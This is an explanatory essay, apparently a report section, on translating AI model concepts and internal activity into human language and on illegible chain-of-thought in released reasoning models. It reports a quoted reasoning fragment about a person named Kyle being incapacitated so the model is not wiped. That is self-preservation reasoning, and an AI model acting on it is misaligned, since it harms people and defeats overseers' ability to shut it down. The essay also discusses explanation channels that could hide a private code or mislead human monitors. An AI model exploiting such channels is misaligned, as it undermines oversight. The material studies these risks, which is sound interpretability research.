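Neologism learning turns the proposal into a method. A language model stores each word, or piece of a word, as a vector, which is what the rest of the network receives when the word appears. The method adds one more:

1. Add a new word to the model's vocabulary, and start its vector as a copy of the vector for some unrelated word, such as "single".
2. Collect questions that end with a request such as "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the blank. Pair each with one response that shows the intended concept and one that does not.
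3. Freeze all the model's existing parameters.
4. Adjust only the new vector, so that the responses that show the concept become more probable.
5. Ask the model what the word means.

Because training changes only the new word, the model behaves exactly as before whenever that word is absent. In an early trial, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim trained a word on the answers that a small model had itself rated highest. When they used the word to ask for "extremely" good answers, the model rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not" good ones. The difference is modest, but one of the "extremely not" good answers was a refusal to give a recipe for tiramisu, which fits the low ratings the model often gave its own refusals.

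A larger follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), taught Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, new words for seven simple concepts. The model could often describe what the words meant, although its training had included no descriptions. For example, it defined a word for deliberately wrong answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

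The researchers checked such self-descriptions with a method called plug-in evaluation. They replaced the new word in a request with the model's description of it and measured whether the answers changed in the same way. In the table, 0% is the model's normal behaviour and 100% matches the training examples.

| Concept | New word | Long description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
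| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentences | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions worked nearly as well as the new words, but they were only partly Gemma's own. The researchers asked Gemma twelve questions about each word, and a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the answers into one instruction. Gemma sometimes behaved as the word required while answering, so Gemini could have inferred part of the meaning from that behaviour.

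When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word it had learned for single-sentence answers, one of its suggestions was "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" to ordinary questions cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median from 37 sentences to 4 in Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never been trained on the new word. Asking for an "unrivaled" answer made Gemma more flattering. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms. Both models come from Google, so similar training may explain why "lack" worked in both. But people don't understand "lack" to mean a short answer, so a description can pass plug-in evaluation and still mislead them.

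All seven concepts were also ones people already had. The follow-up's closest example to a machine concept was a word for answers that a stronger Gemini model would rate as more probable than a reference answer. With this word, 67% of Gemma's answers met that standard, compared with 28% when the researchers put five examples in the prompt instead. This shows that a new word can transfer a concept from one machine to another, but not whether a person could learn the concept from Gemma's description of the word. The experiment with grandmasters remains the better model for testing that.

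### Models as teachers

In a conversation, a person who doesn't understand a description can ask for another one. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a model should teach its user over a long conversation while tracking what the user knows and where they are confused. They imagine a talking version of AlphaZero that would detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, introduce a new word for a superhuman concept, and set puzzles slightly beyond the player's current ability. Schut and colleagues suggest a simpler method, in which players try their own moves against AlphaZero to find out why it rejected them.

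Kim and colleagues present a proposal rather than an experiment, and they expect the method to be hard to evaluate. Each lesson changes with the learner's replies, and a language model can only partly stand in for a human student. They also accept that a conversation may miss important behaviour and that the method relies on a cooperative model. To make deception harder, they suggest that researchers alter a model's internal activity while it explains itself, much as surgeons talk to awake patients while operating on their brains.

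To teach well, even a cooperative tutor needs an accurate picture of what its student will find clear and convincing, but the same picture would let it give explanations that satisfy the student without being true. If developers rewarded tutors for their students' satisfaction, they could easily end up with the human simulator instead of the direct translator. It would be safer to reward tutors for their students' success on new problems with independently known answers. Chess has such problems, but the hospital's engineers would have to create them, for example by running some of the update plans on a copy of the network.

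### Turning internal activity into sentences

Other methods translate a model's internal activity directly instead of relying on the model's account of itself. An activation oracle is a copy of a language model that researchers have trained to answer questions about internal activity taken from the original. They insert the activity into the oracle's prompt, where a few words would otherwise go, and add a question in English. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes training the oracle on tasks with known answers, such as answering questions about a hidden instruction or predicting the surrounding text. In one test, the oracle had to recover a secret word from a model trained to hide it.

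An oracle may fail to report a concept that is present in the activity. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes such blind spots in fine-tuned oracles. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, studied how far to trust the answers an oracle does give. For free-text answers, the best-calibrated measure of confidence was how often twenty sampled answers agreed. Checking agreement helps to identify guesses, but an oracle with a blind spot could give the same wrong answer twenty times.

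Oracles also need someone to think of the right question, which Anthropic's natural language autoencoders don't require. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The first copy turns a list of numbers h that records the model's activity into a short English text, and the second turns the text back into numbers ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making |h − ĥ|² small, so the text has to carry information about h. The trained autoencoders explained 60–80% of the variance in the activity.

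This arrangement is a signalling game in which the reward doesn't require the text to be readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude, and added a KL penalty. In early runs without the summaries, the text sometimes degenerated into nonsense while the reconstruction improved. With both measures in place, paraphrasing the text or translating it into French did little damage to the reconstruction, which suggests that the copies were mostly using words in their ordinary senses.

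The autoencoder's explanations helped researchers find out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to questions in English. The explanations suggested that the model was representing the user as a native Russian speaker well before it replied. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

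But the explanations also contain many false statements. For example, given a text about Korean historical records, the autoencoder might name a king the text never mentions. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), 64% of the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's claims about themes fitted the text, compared with 28% of its claims about named entities and 24% about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the explanations for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several points in a text.

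### Telling a faithful translation from a plausible one

A good reconstruction does not guarantee that the English is true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* compares two autoencoders trained using a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, one on Claude's ordinary summaries and the other on deliberately false ones. They explained 70% and 68% of the variance, respectively, although 99.3% of the second one's claims did not fit the text. Even for the first, the share of claims that fitted the text fell from 21% to 7.6% during training. Both usually got the last word of the text right, which may have been enough for much of the reconstruction.

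Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that no reconstruction score, however high, can rule out text that misleads human readers. Suppose the first copy swaps "rabbit" and "mouse" in everything it writes and the second copy swaps them back. The reconstruction is exactly as good as before, but a human reader would mistake every rabbit for a mouse.

Denamganaï also tested whether the explanations help a language model tell a true account of a conversation from fluent versions with one or two details changed. On a scale where 0% is the score with mismatched explanations and 100% is a perfect ranking, a reader scored 12% with the explanations for Qwen and about 25% with those for Gemma 3 12B. The same reader scored 92–100% with the conversation itself. An activation oracle's answers led to a score of 19%, though the oracle was asked only one generic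 question. The explanations were much more useful for identifying which conversation the activity came from, which would make sense if their themes are more reliable than their details.

People don't need an autoencoder to tell them what is in a conversation they can read. Denamganaï therefore also asked whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, which the conversation doesn't settle. A simple probe could find this in the model's activity, but the autoencoders' explanations never mentioned the hint. So the explanations were weakest on the kind of fact people would most want them to reveal.

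Testing whether an edit to an explanation changes the model's behaviour gives stronger evidence than judging whether the explanation sounds plausible. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", the autoencoder's text mentioned rabbits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbits to mice, turned both versions of the text back into activity, and added the difference to the model's own activity. The rhyme changed as intended in about half the attempts. In another test, they asked for an odd number but told the model that even numbers would earn a reward, and it nearly always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made odd numbers much more common. The second result is more convincing because the edit never mentioned odd numbers, yet the model's behaviour changed as the ordinary meaning of "penalty" would predict.

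The hospital's engineers could combine this kind of edit with a test like the grandmasters'. Suppose a readout describes their unlabelled feature as "faults that spread through the backup servers". They could write a close rival, such as "faults that spread through the oldest servers", and use each description to predict which new plans the system will reject. If the predictions match for 95 of 100 plans, only the other 5 can show which description is better, so the engineers should look for more plans like those 5. They wouldn't need to know the feature's meaning in advance, but they would need to think of the right rival. A description that is wrong in a way nobody has imagined could pass every test, just as "grue" fits every emerald examined so far.

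## How people's own concepts and words change after years of contact with AI

The four grandmasters each saw AlphaZero's solutions to about a dozen puzzles. Professional Go players have been able to learn from superhuman programs since about 2017, and their game records show how their play has changed. In 2026 mathematicians began to receive important proofs from AI systems and had to make sense of them. People and machines can come to understand each other better because the people change, so it matters which concepts and words people adopt and which they give up.

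### Professional Go before and after AlphaGo

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021. It covers the first 60 moves of each game, where players seem to learn most from AI.

To measure the quality of a move, they gave the position to KataGo, a superhuman Go program. KataGo chose its own best move, then estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the one the player had made. With both chances in per cent, the index is

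quality = 100 − (W_KataGo − W_player).

If KataGo's move would win 55% of the time and the player's move 52%, the player's move scores 97. A game's novelty score is 60 minus the number of the first move that produced a sequence missing from all earlier records, so a game that leaves the known sequences at move 10 scores 50.

The quality of players' moves changed little between 1950 and 2016 and then rose sharply. The novelty of moves tends to fall over the years, because past games use up the possible openings, but it jumped at about the same time. In comparisons of moves by the same player at the same stage of the game, familiar moves improved by 0.60 percentage points after superhuman programs arrived. A player makes about 30 of the first 60 moves, so if the gains simply add up, players lost about 18 percentage points less of their chance of winning over those moves.

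Novel moves improved by 1.11 points, going from 0.61 points worse than familiar moves to 0.09 points worse. But each game has only one novel move by this definition, so nearly all the improvement came from other moves. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established whether novelty caused the improvement.

The quality index is also biased because KataGo's estimates are based on superhuman play afterwards. A move can therefore score well even if the player who chose it would not know how to follow it up.

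### Copying a move and understanding it

The players' improvement does not seem to come only from memorising the programs' moves. When Shin and colleagues removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining moves still showed a similar improvement. The quality of moves 21 to 50 also rose, although 99% of games have left all known sequences by move 21. Players also replied better to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line, when a memorised sequence would no longer help.

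The researchers added 600,000 moves from games between AI programs to the records, dated just before 2016. If players had been repeating sequences from such games, many of their moves should no longer have counted as novel, but the novelty trend hardly changed.

Together these tests make it very unlikely that players were only reciting memorized moves, though a move that differs from KataGo's first choice may still be its second choice or another program's first, and 600,000 moves are a small sample of what players could have studied. The tests are weaker evidence that players understand why the machine's moves work. A player could learn that a certain kind of move works in a certain kind of position, and use it correctly in new games, without knowing the reason. That player has acquired a concept but may not notice when an unusual feature of the board makes the move fail. Researchers could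 test for this by asking players to explain their moves or predict exceptions, since game records contain neither explanations nor predictions.

### The unit distance proof

Reasons are easier to see in mathematics, because a proof has to include them. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and he conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. OpenAI announced on 20 May 2026 that an unreleased model had found a counterexample (Quanta Magazine, 2026). *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, contains a simplified proof and reflections by each of its nine authors.

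Erdős had used the points of a square grid, which a number theorist can treat as the whole numbers of a system that includes the square root of −1. The natural way to generalise this is to pick a richer number system and take ever larger regions of it. Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains that this gives the same result as the grid whichever system is used, so nothing suggests that the choice of system matters. The model instead kept the region a fixed size and moved through a sequence of increasingly complex number systems.

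Most of the proof's ingredients were decades old or already had other uses. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from number systems of limited complexity. He had considered letting the complexity grow, but found the idea "very scary" because such attempts often fail. Arul Shankar called the proof very "human", though extremely ingenious. Melanie Matchett Wood believes the same group of experts could have found it in a similar amount of time, but would have had little reason to try.

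Timothy Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints that would let experts reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits and the reconstruction takes time t, the difficulty is roughly 2ᵏ + t, because experts without the hints could try all 2ᵏ possibilities. The first hint here might be to look for a counterexample, and a later one to try number systems of increasing complexity. Gowers guesses that the full series is fairly short. This resembles Hu's idea that a speaker passes on a concept with a small seed. A few hints are enough here because the experts already know nearly everything the proof uses.

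The mathematicians also improved the proof, which is stronger evidence that they understood it than checking it would be. The model's version needed many prime numbers to behave in a special way. After reading it, Sawin saw that one was enough. The simplified proof guarantees growth like n raised to the power 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. By 27 May, Sawin had raised the exponent to 1.014, as *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026) reports. But Thomas Bloom thought some geometers would be disappointed that the proof introduced no powerful new geometric tools.

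People understood the argument before a computer checked it. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line version of the argument in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. This version assumes two older theorems without proving them.

Mathematicians digested some later results just as quickly. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, an Anthropic mathematician announced on 20 July that the company's Fable model had disproved the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture. The mathematician Terence Tao posted a "digestion" of the counterexample the next day (listed in *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics*, 2026). On 6 October, OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Number theorists had worked through the proof by 19 October. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens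 Now?* (2026) reports that the proof used no new concepts but revealed hidden connections between old ones.

These cases probably make AI results look easier to follow than they generally are. OpenAI announced 377 results on 6 October, and the same article contrasts this proof with other recent AI proofs that human experts had not worked through. Mathematicians start with the results that matter most to them, so nobody knows how many of the others would be as easy to follow.

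### A proof that people trusted before they understood it

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, implies that the prime numbers stay close to their expected distribution. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude, written in about 17 million lines of Lean. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) reports that the two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day. Several independently written checkers had accepted it, and two of these have been formally proved never to accept a false proof.

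Nobody had yet written the argument out for human readers. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard remarked that "we don't even know why the theorem is true", according to McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026).

People could trust the proof without following it because they understood the statement. Lean's library already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis, and the organisations confirmed that this was what Alpöge had proved. For the hospital's engineers to rely on a checked proof that an update plan is safe, someone would first have to define "safe" precisely enough for a computer. The proof would not cover any danger that the definition left out.

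The proof was unreadable partly by Alpöge's choice. Alpöge let it grow because it would be unreadable anyway, and expected most of it to be unnecessary. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge first gave the length of the written argument as over 250,000 pages, then admitted this was a joke and the true figure was about 60,000. Within five days there was a version of about 76,000 lines. *Pruned or Rewritten?* (2026) quotes that version's notice, which calls it "a rewriting" of Alpöge's proof, and its credits, which name Claude and colleagues at Anthropic.

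Accounts for human readers followed. An early guide ran to 265 pages but left thirteen of its hypotheses unproved. *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu, 2026) appeared on 27 November, a week after the release, and gives a full proof in more than 550 pages. It follows a shortened version of Alpöge's construction, relies only on results in the existing literature and never refers to the Lean code. Its chapters cover tools that number theorists already use, such as theta lifts, Hecke operators and Selmer groups. Alpöge began by trying to adapt an older method that Sergei Stepanov had used for a related problem.

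The proof provides no clear example of a concept that people lack. It is hard to understand because of how many familiar ideas it uses and how they fit together. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) compares it to AlphaGo's move 37, but that move came without reasons, whereas a formal proof contains a reason for every step. A person could check any one step and still be unable to say why the theorem is true.

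Tao (2026) argues in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that a proof must be more than correct and readable to contribute to its field. Other mathematicians have to restate the result in its natural generality, find the right proof rather than the first one, and connect it to what they know. Tao calls this canonicalization, and considers it the slowest stage and the one that AI tools can do least to speed up. On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a lecture theatre in Cambridge to hear about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, 2026). That was eleven days after the proof's release, far too early to judge whether canonicalization would succeed.

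### Words that people pick up from language models

Millions of people talk to language models, and some of the models' typical wording has entered ordinary speech. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024) examined over a million hours of recordings, treating the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as a natural experiment. It found that people used words typical of ChatGPT more often after the release, even in spontaneous speech.

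Speech is better evidence of AI's influence on people's vocabulary than writing is, because a model may have written a given text. But some recorded speakers may have been reading from a script or repeating something they had just read. We also can't tell from a change across a whole population who learned a word from a chatbot and who picked it up from a friend.

People can start using a word more often without changing what they mean by it. Someone who starts to say "delve" instead of "dig" has adopted a convention and probably has the same concepts as before. A change in concepts would be harder to detect, because researchers would have to show that people now apply a word such as "fair" to different cases, and they can't do that by counting words.

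### Who adapts to whom

Go players adapted to AI programs by playing moves closer to those the programs recommend, while the programs did not need to model how people think. After losing to AlphaGo, Lee Sedol wondered whether the moves he had always known were the right ones. Mathematicians, by contrast, mostly kept their concepts and reworked the machine's proofs to fit them. One likely reason is that a Go player can win with a move without being able to explain it, while mathematicians want the explanation itself. Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* describes an October 2024 workshop where several mathematicians agreed that they did not mind whether a person or a computer solved their favourite problem and just wanted to read the proof.

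Mathematicians' preference for illuminating proofs may not survive if machines produce proofs much faster than people can digest them. Tao, whom McBurnett quotes, wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to solve a problem and more for digesting solutions. Boston Review cites the mathematician William Thurston's view that mathematicians' achievement is to advance human understanding of mathematics. A system that can manage 17 million lines has little need for the concept of an illuminating proof. Yudkowsky expected machines to lack reflective concepts of this kind, because their boundaries depend on what human minds find easy.

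None of these studies shows that people have lost a concept. Go players may have dropped some traditional strategies, but Shin and colleagues don't establish how styles of play changed. If those strategies were worse, players lost little by dropping them. But a slightly wrong rule of thumb can still help a person who cannot calculate as far ahead as KataGo.

Losing a concept would be more serious where people need it to judge the AI system. Suppose a hospital's engineers used to ask whether staff could reverse an update by hand, but the AI planning system doesn't classify plans that way. After some years of discussing plans in the system's terms, the engineers might stop asking. Their assessments would then match the system's more often, and a test of mutual understanding would show an improvement despite the loss.

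Future systems could lose the concept too. Tao points out that AI tools for mathematics owe their success to training on theories that people developed and revised over centuries. If the engineers no longer record whether staff can reverse an update, the next planning system will have no examples from which to learn why that mattered.

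## What is observed in the written reasoning of released models

Go players and mathematicians learned from finished moves and proofs, but people usually have to read a reasoning model's chain of thought to find out how it reached an answer. Published samples range from plain English to phrases that nobody has managed to interpret.

### Mixed languages in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes an early example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. The developers rewarded correct final answers and a format that separated the reasoning from the answer, but nothing about the reasoning itself. The model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought.

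The developers attribute the language mixing to the base model, which was trained on text in several languages, especially the two being mixed. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, are unsure how far this counts as language drift, because bilingual people also switch languages as they talk. Someone who knows both languages could still follow the reasoning, as long as the words keep their usual meanings.

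At one point in training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero also began to use the word "wait" much more often, typically when it went back over earlier steps. This did not make its reasoning harder to understand, since the meaning of "wait" is clear in that context. When training its successor, DeepSeek-R1, the developers added a reward for keeping to one language.

### Strange words in OpenAI's models

The reasoning of OpenAI's models has been harder for readers to understand. *人类，越来越难理解AI* ("Humans find AI harder and harder to understand"; Techno 之王, 2026) summarises a podcast interview with Bronson Schoen, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research who has read a great deal of this reasoning in its raw form. As training went on, the words "craft", "vantage", "illusions", "disclaim" and "marinade" became much more common, until they were far more frequent than in ordinary English. Schoen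 estimated that about a third of the uses were close to the usual meaning and that the rest were too vague to interpret. This is one reader's estimate, reported second-hand, so the exact share is unreliable.

The evaluator METR has published other samples. Its 2025 report on GPT-5 includes a passage with stray quotation marks where words should be. Sullivan and Koller reproduce part of this passage. METR also noted that "marinade" came up many times, but could not determine what the word meant. In November 2025, METR examined 81 transcripts from a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It found similar language in them and limited evidence that there was less of it.

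| Words in the reasoning | What readers could make of them |
|---|---|
| "if Kyle incapacitated perhaps wipe stops" | Clear in context: if Kyle is out of action, perhaps nobody will delete the model |
| "let's craft message to final" | Fairly clear: the model is about to compose its answer to the user |
| "banned crates or code illusions" | Partly clear: two reasons why a program might be invalid, the first being forbidden software libraries |
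| "we also must ensure marinade" | A guess: some kind of requirement |
| "disclaimer illusions", in the middle of a mathematics problem | Nothing |
| "But forging above", "Ear illusions" | Nothing, although the passage soon turns to the final steps of some code |

Asking the model hasn't settled what the words mean. When one user quoted the "marinade" sentence to GPT-5 and asked about it, it answered that the word was its shorthand for a hard requirement. That meaning fits the sentence well, but another user who tried something similar several times got a range of unrelated answers. According to Schoen, a model asked in conversation about its use of "illusions" will deny having used the word.

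The published fragments also don't reliably show how common such language is, because people tend to publish the strangest ones. A participant in the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours* agrees that the strange language is real but objects that the examples are cherry-picked. A more typical passage from GPT-5 is terse and slightly ungrammatical, but an attentive reader can follow it.

Outsiders seldom see the raw reasoning of closed models, so they cannot easily check how it is written. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) excludes models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google because these companies' interfaces supply only summaries, which can be in good English even if the original reasoning is not. METR saw raw reasoning under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed and approved its reports before publication. In its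 report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) states that the review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on non-public information.

### Shorthand, noise or new meanings

The odd passages might be a useful shorthand, leftovers of training that do nothing, or ordinary words that now mean something else. Jose's experiment in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), which used an AI judge to look for meaningless text in models' reasoning, helps narrow this down. Sullivan and Koller report that some frontier models produced such text within otherwise valid reasoning, and that removing it made their performance considerably worse.

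This is evidence that at least some of the passages are useful. Sullivan and Koller infer that the model can still read the text. But a model may do worse after any cut that leaves its reasoning disjointed, or the extra text may give it more room for latent reasoning, whatever the words are. Replacing each strange passage with an equally long one from an unrelated problem would help to separate these possibilities. If the model then did as well as with the original passage, the particular words would not matter. The grading also depends on an AI judge, which may be able to read things that people can't, or may dismiss an abbreviation that a specialist would recognise.

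Schoen favours the shorthand explanation. Nothing in training requires the chain of thought to be standard English, so models abbreviate, much as people do when they jot notes on a phone. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, makes a similar comparison in an article for CNN by Eadicicco (2026), *What happens if AI agents start speaking their own language?* Shorthand explains the sentence about Kyle well, since it only lacks a few small words. It explains "disclaimer illusions" less well, because that phrase adds words to a calculation that has nothing to do with disclaimers.

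People may produce more nonsense than they realise. A commenter on *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) suggests that people avoid babbling in words because it is embarrassing, but can hide their incoherence in private thought. If so, a chain of thought might contain the sort of half-formed material that people never write down, and it would be a mistake to look for a message in every phrase.

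If a word has acquired a new meaning, readers could in principle learn it. Researchers could test a guess at the meaning by adapting Hewitt and colleagues' plug-in evaluation, which replaces a new word with its supposed definition. For example, they could replace "marinade" with "requirement" in many chains of thought, let the model continue from the edited text, and compare the results with those from the original text. They would also have to try deleting the word, because if that made no difference either, the word probably had no meaning to preserve. These tests require editing a model's raw reasoning and restarting the model from there, which people outside OpenAI generally can't do.

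The evidence so far suggests that some of these words are used meaningfully and others may be useless habits. "Craft" has a fairly consistent use that people have worked out. "Illusions" appears in samples from both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so it is probably not a passing accident, but a useless habit could also persist if the two models had similar training. None of these words is good evidence of a concept that people lack. If "marinade" does mean a requirement, it is only an unusual word for a familiar concept.

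### How much a weaker reader gains

A chain of thought can also be hard to follow because it skips steps, even when every word in it is ordinary. To measure whether reasoning contains enough steps to help a less capable reader, Roytburg and colleagues gave 12 open-weight models 5,000 competition mathematics problems, 448 graduate-level science questions and 1,585 logic puzzles from law school admission tests. The models produced 84,396 chains of thought.

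Their measure, transfer utility, works as follows:

1. Take a problem that all the reasoning models answered correctly.
2. Cut one model's chain of thought off partway.
3. Give the problem and the partial reasoning to a much weaker model, and let it continue.
4. Check whether the weaker model's answer is right.
5. Repeat with longer and longer portions, and average the results.

Let μ(x) be the share of problems the weaker models solve after seeing the first x% of the reasoning. Transfer utility is then

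TU = the average of μ(x) over x = 2, 4, 6, …, 100.

In an invented example, a weak reader solves 30% of problems after reading a quarter of the reasoning, 50% after half, 60% after three quarters and 90% at the end. The average over these four points is 57.5%. If the score stayed at 30% until the reader reached the end and only then rose to 90%, the average would be 45%. In the second case, the reader may have learned little except the answer.

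The weaker models were Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B (about 1 billion). Neither was trained specifically to write out its reasoning. In the table, rank 1 for usefulness means the highest transfer utility, and rank 1 for brevity means the shortest reasoning.

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for usefulness | Rank for brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 | 5 |
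| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68% | 10 | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 6 | 7 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 5 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 8 | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 1 |

Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, so the more accurate models tended to be less useful to weaker readers. In the abstract, they make the stronger claim that the highest-performing models rank lowest. This describes the two GPT-OSS models fairly well, but Kimi-K2-Thinking ranks third for accuracy and first for usefulness, and DeepSeek-R1, with the same rounded accuracy, ranks third for usefulness. Magistral-Small, a model of middling accuracy, produced the least useful reasoning.

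The correlation is also less certain than the paper's 95% confidence interval of −0.42 to −0.36 suggests. Each data point is one model on one set of problems, so the 36 points come from only 12 models. Even if all 36 were independent, the usual formula would give an interval of roughly −0.64 to −0.07. The overall ranks in the table correlate at only about −0.17, which can easily happen by chance with 12 models. The results show that high accuracy doesn't guarantee useful reasoning, but they are weak evidence that greater capability makes reasoning less useful.

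Length makes a larger difference. Longer reasoning was generally more useful, with a correlation of 0.68. OpenReasoning-32B wrote 5,716 tokens (words or pieces of words) on average, while Gemma-3-12B wrote 686. When the researchers controlled for length, the negative correlation with accuracy hardly changed, to −0.37, so length was not the whole explanation. To check whether weak readers were simply copying an answer that appeared early, they left out every portion that already contained the correct answer, and the ranking of the models was similar.

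Reasoning that helps a weak model solve a problem might also help it find mistakes. The researchers therefore had weak models judge the correctness of chains of thought, some of which contained errors. In mathematics, a weak model that called a chain of thought wrong was more often right when the author model's reasoning had high transfer utility. The correlation was 0.90 for errors the researchers inserted and 0.87 for natural ones. For the graduate-level science questions, the relationship disappeared once they controlled for length. Their explanation is that a reader needs facts to judge a scientific argument, and the argument can't always supply them. The hospital's engineers could similarly follow every step of an argument for an update plan and miss a false claim about the network.

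The study's readers were small language models, and people may need something different. A long, repetitive explanation could help a small model but exhaust a person. The measure covers only problems that all 12 models solved, so it cannot show how readable reasoning becomes on problems near the limit of what models can do. Roytburg and colleagues found that three reward models, which developers use to score outputs in training, barely distinguished more useful from less useful reasoning when all the answers were correct. So there may be more room for improvement than these rankings suggest.

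### Claudish

The text that AI systems write for users can also be hard to read. "Claudish" is a nickname for the dense English of Anthropic's Claude models and other coding agents. A blog post on slhck.info (2026) tentatively credits the name to Wharton professor Ethan Mollick. In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, computer scientist Yuntian Deng describes it as very concise statements about complicated relationships, written in compact technical vocabulary such as "gated on" and "load-bearing".

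Deng built a translator for Claudish. One of its examples, which Sullivan and Koller quote, turns "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" into "Only owners can merge". The translation loses nothing, which suggests that Claudish is difficult because of its wording and not because it expresses new concepts. Deng found that many of the words already existed in some technical field. A model can draw on the jargon of many fields at once, but few readers know the jargon of more than one or two.

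Some complaints are about more than vocabulary. The slhck.info post is by a user who changed the model's default instructions after reading that a fix was needed "so a hung study can't wedge the deep-link". When a person asked for a corrected second version of a report, Claude wrote it for a reader who had studied the first version in detail. A new reader couldn't follow such a document even if every sentence were good English. The model misjudged what its reader knew, much as the observer in Rane and colleagues' mazes misjudged what Alice knew.

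In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) tested whether complaints that AI-generated language is hard to understand have a measurable basis. They collected 120 conversations, 45 coding sessions and 980 essays from language models, and counted features that earlier experiments had linked to slow or difficult reading. These included rare word combinations, strings of three or more nouns, nouns used as verbs ("calendar it"), and inanimate subjects with verbs that normally take a living subject (a conversation "is eating its own tail").

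All nine of the frontier and near-frontier models in the study used more rare word combinations and more lifeless subjects of this kind than comparable human writing. The comparison was imperfect because the model conversations were compared with film and television subtitles, which are probably simpler than most explanations. Clark and colleagues therefore also translated each sentence into Japanese and back to get a paraphrase with roughly the same content. The paraphrases usually contained fewer of the difficult features, which shows that easier wordings were available. Translation tends to make any text more ordinary, but it changed the older Llama models' text much less.

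In the open Olmo family, the effects grew from the base model to the version trained to follow instructions, and again to the reasoning model. But newer models are not always harder to read. Claude Opus 5.5 had lower levels of the difficult features than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons. *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) reports a separate analysis by the marketing agency Graphite, in which a measure of difference from human word choice fell from 0.064 for Opus 5 to 0.052 for Opus 5.5. Neither analysis tested whether people understood the newer model better, but both are evidence that a more capable successor can write more like people.

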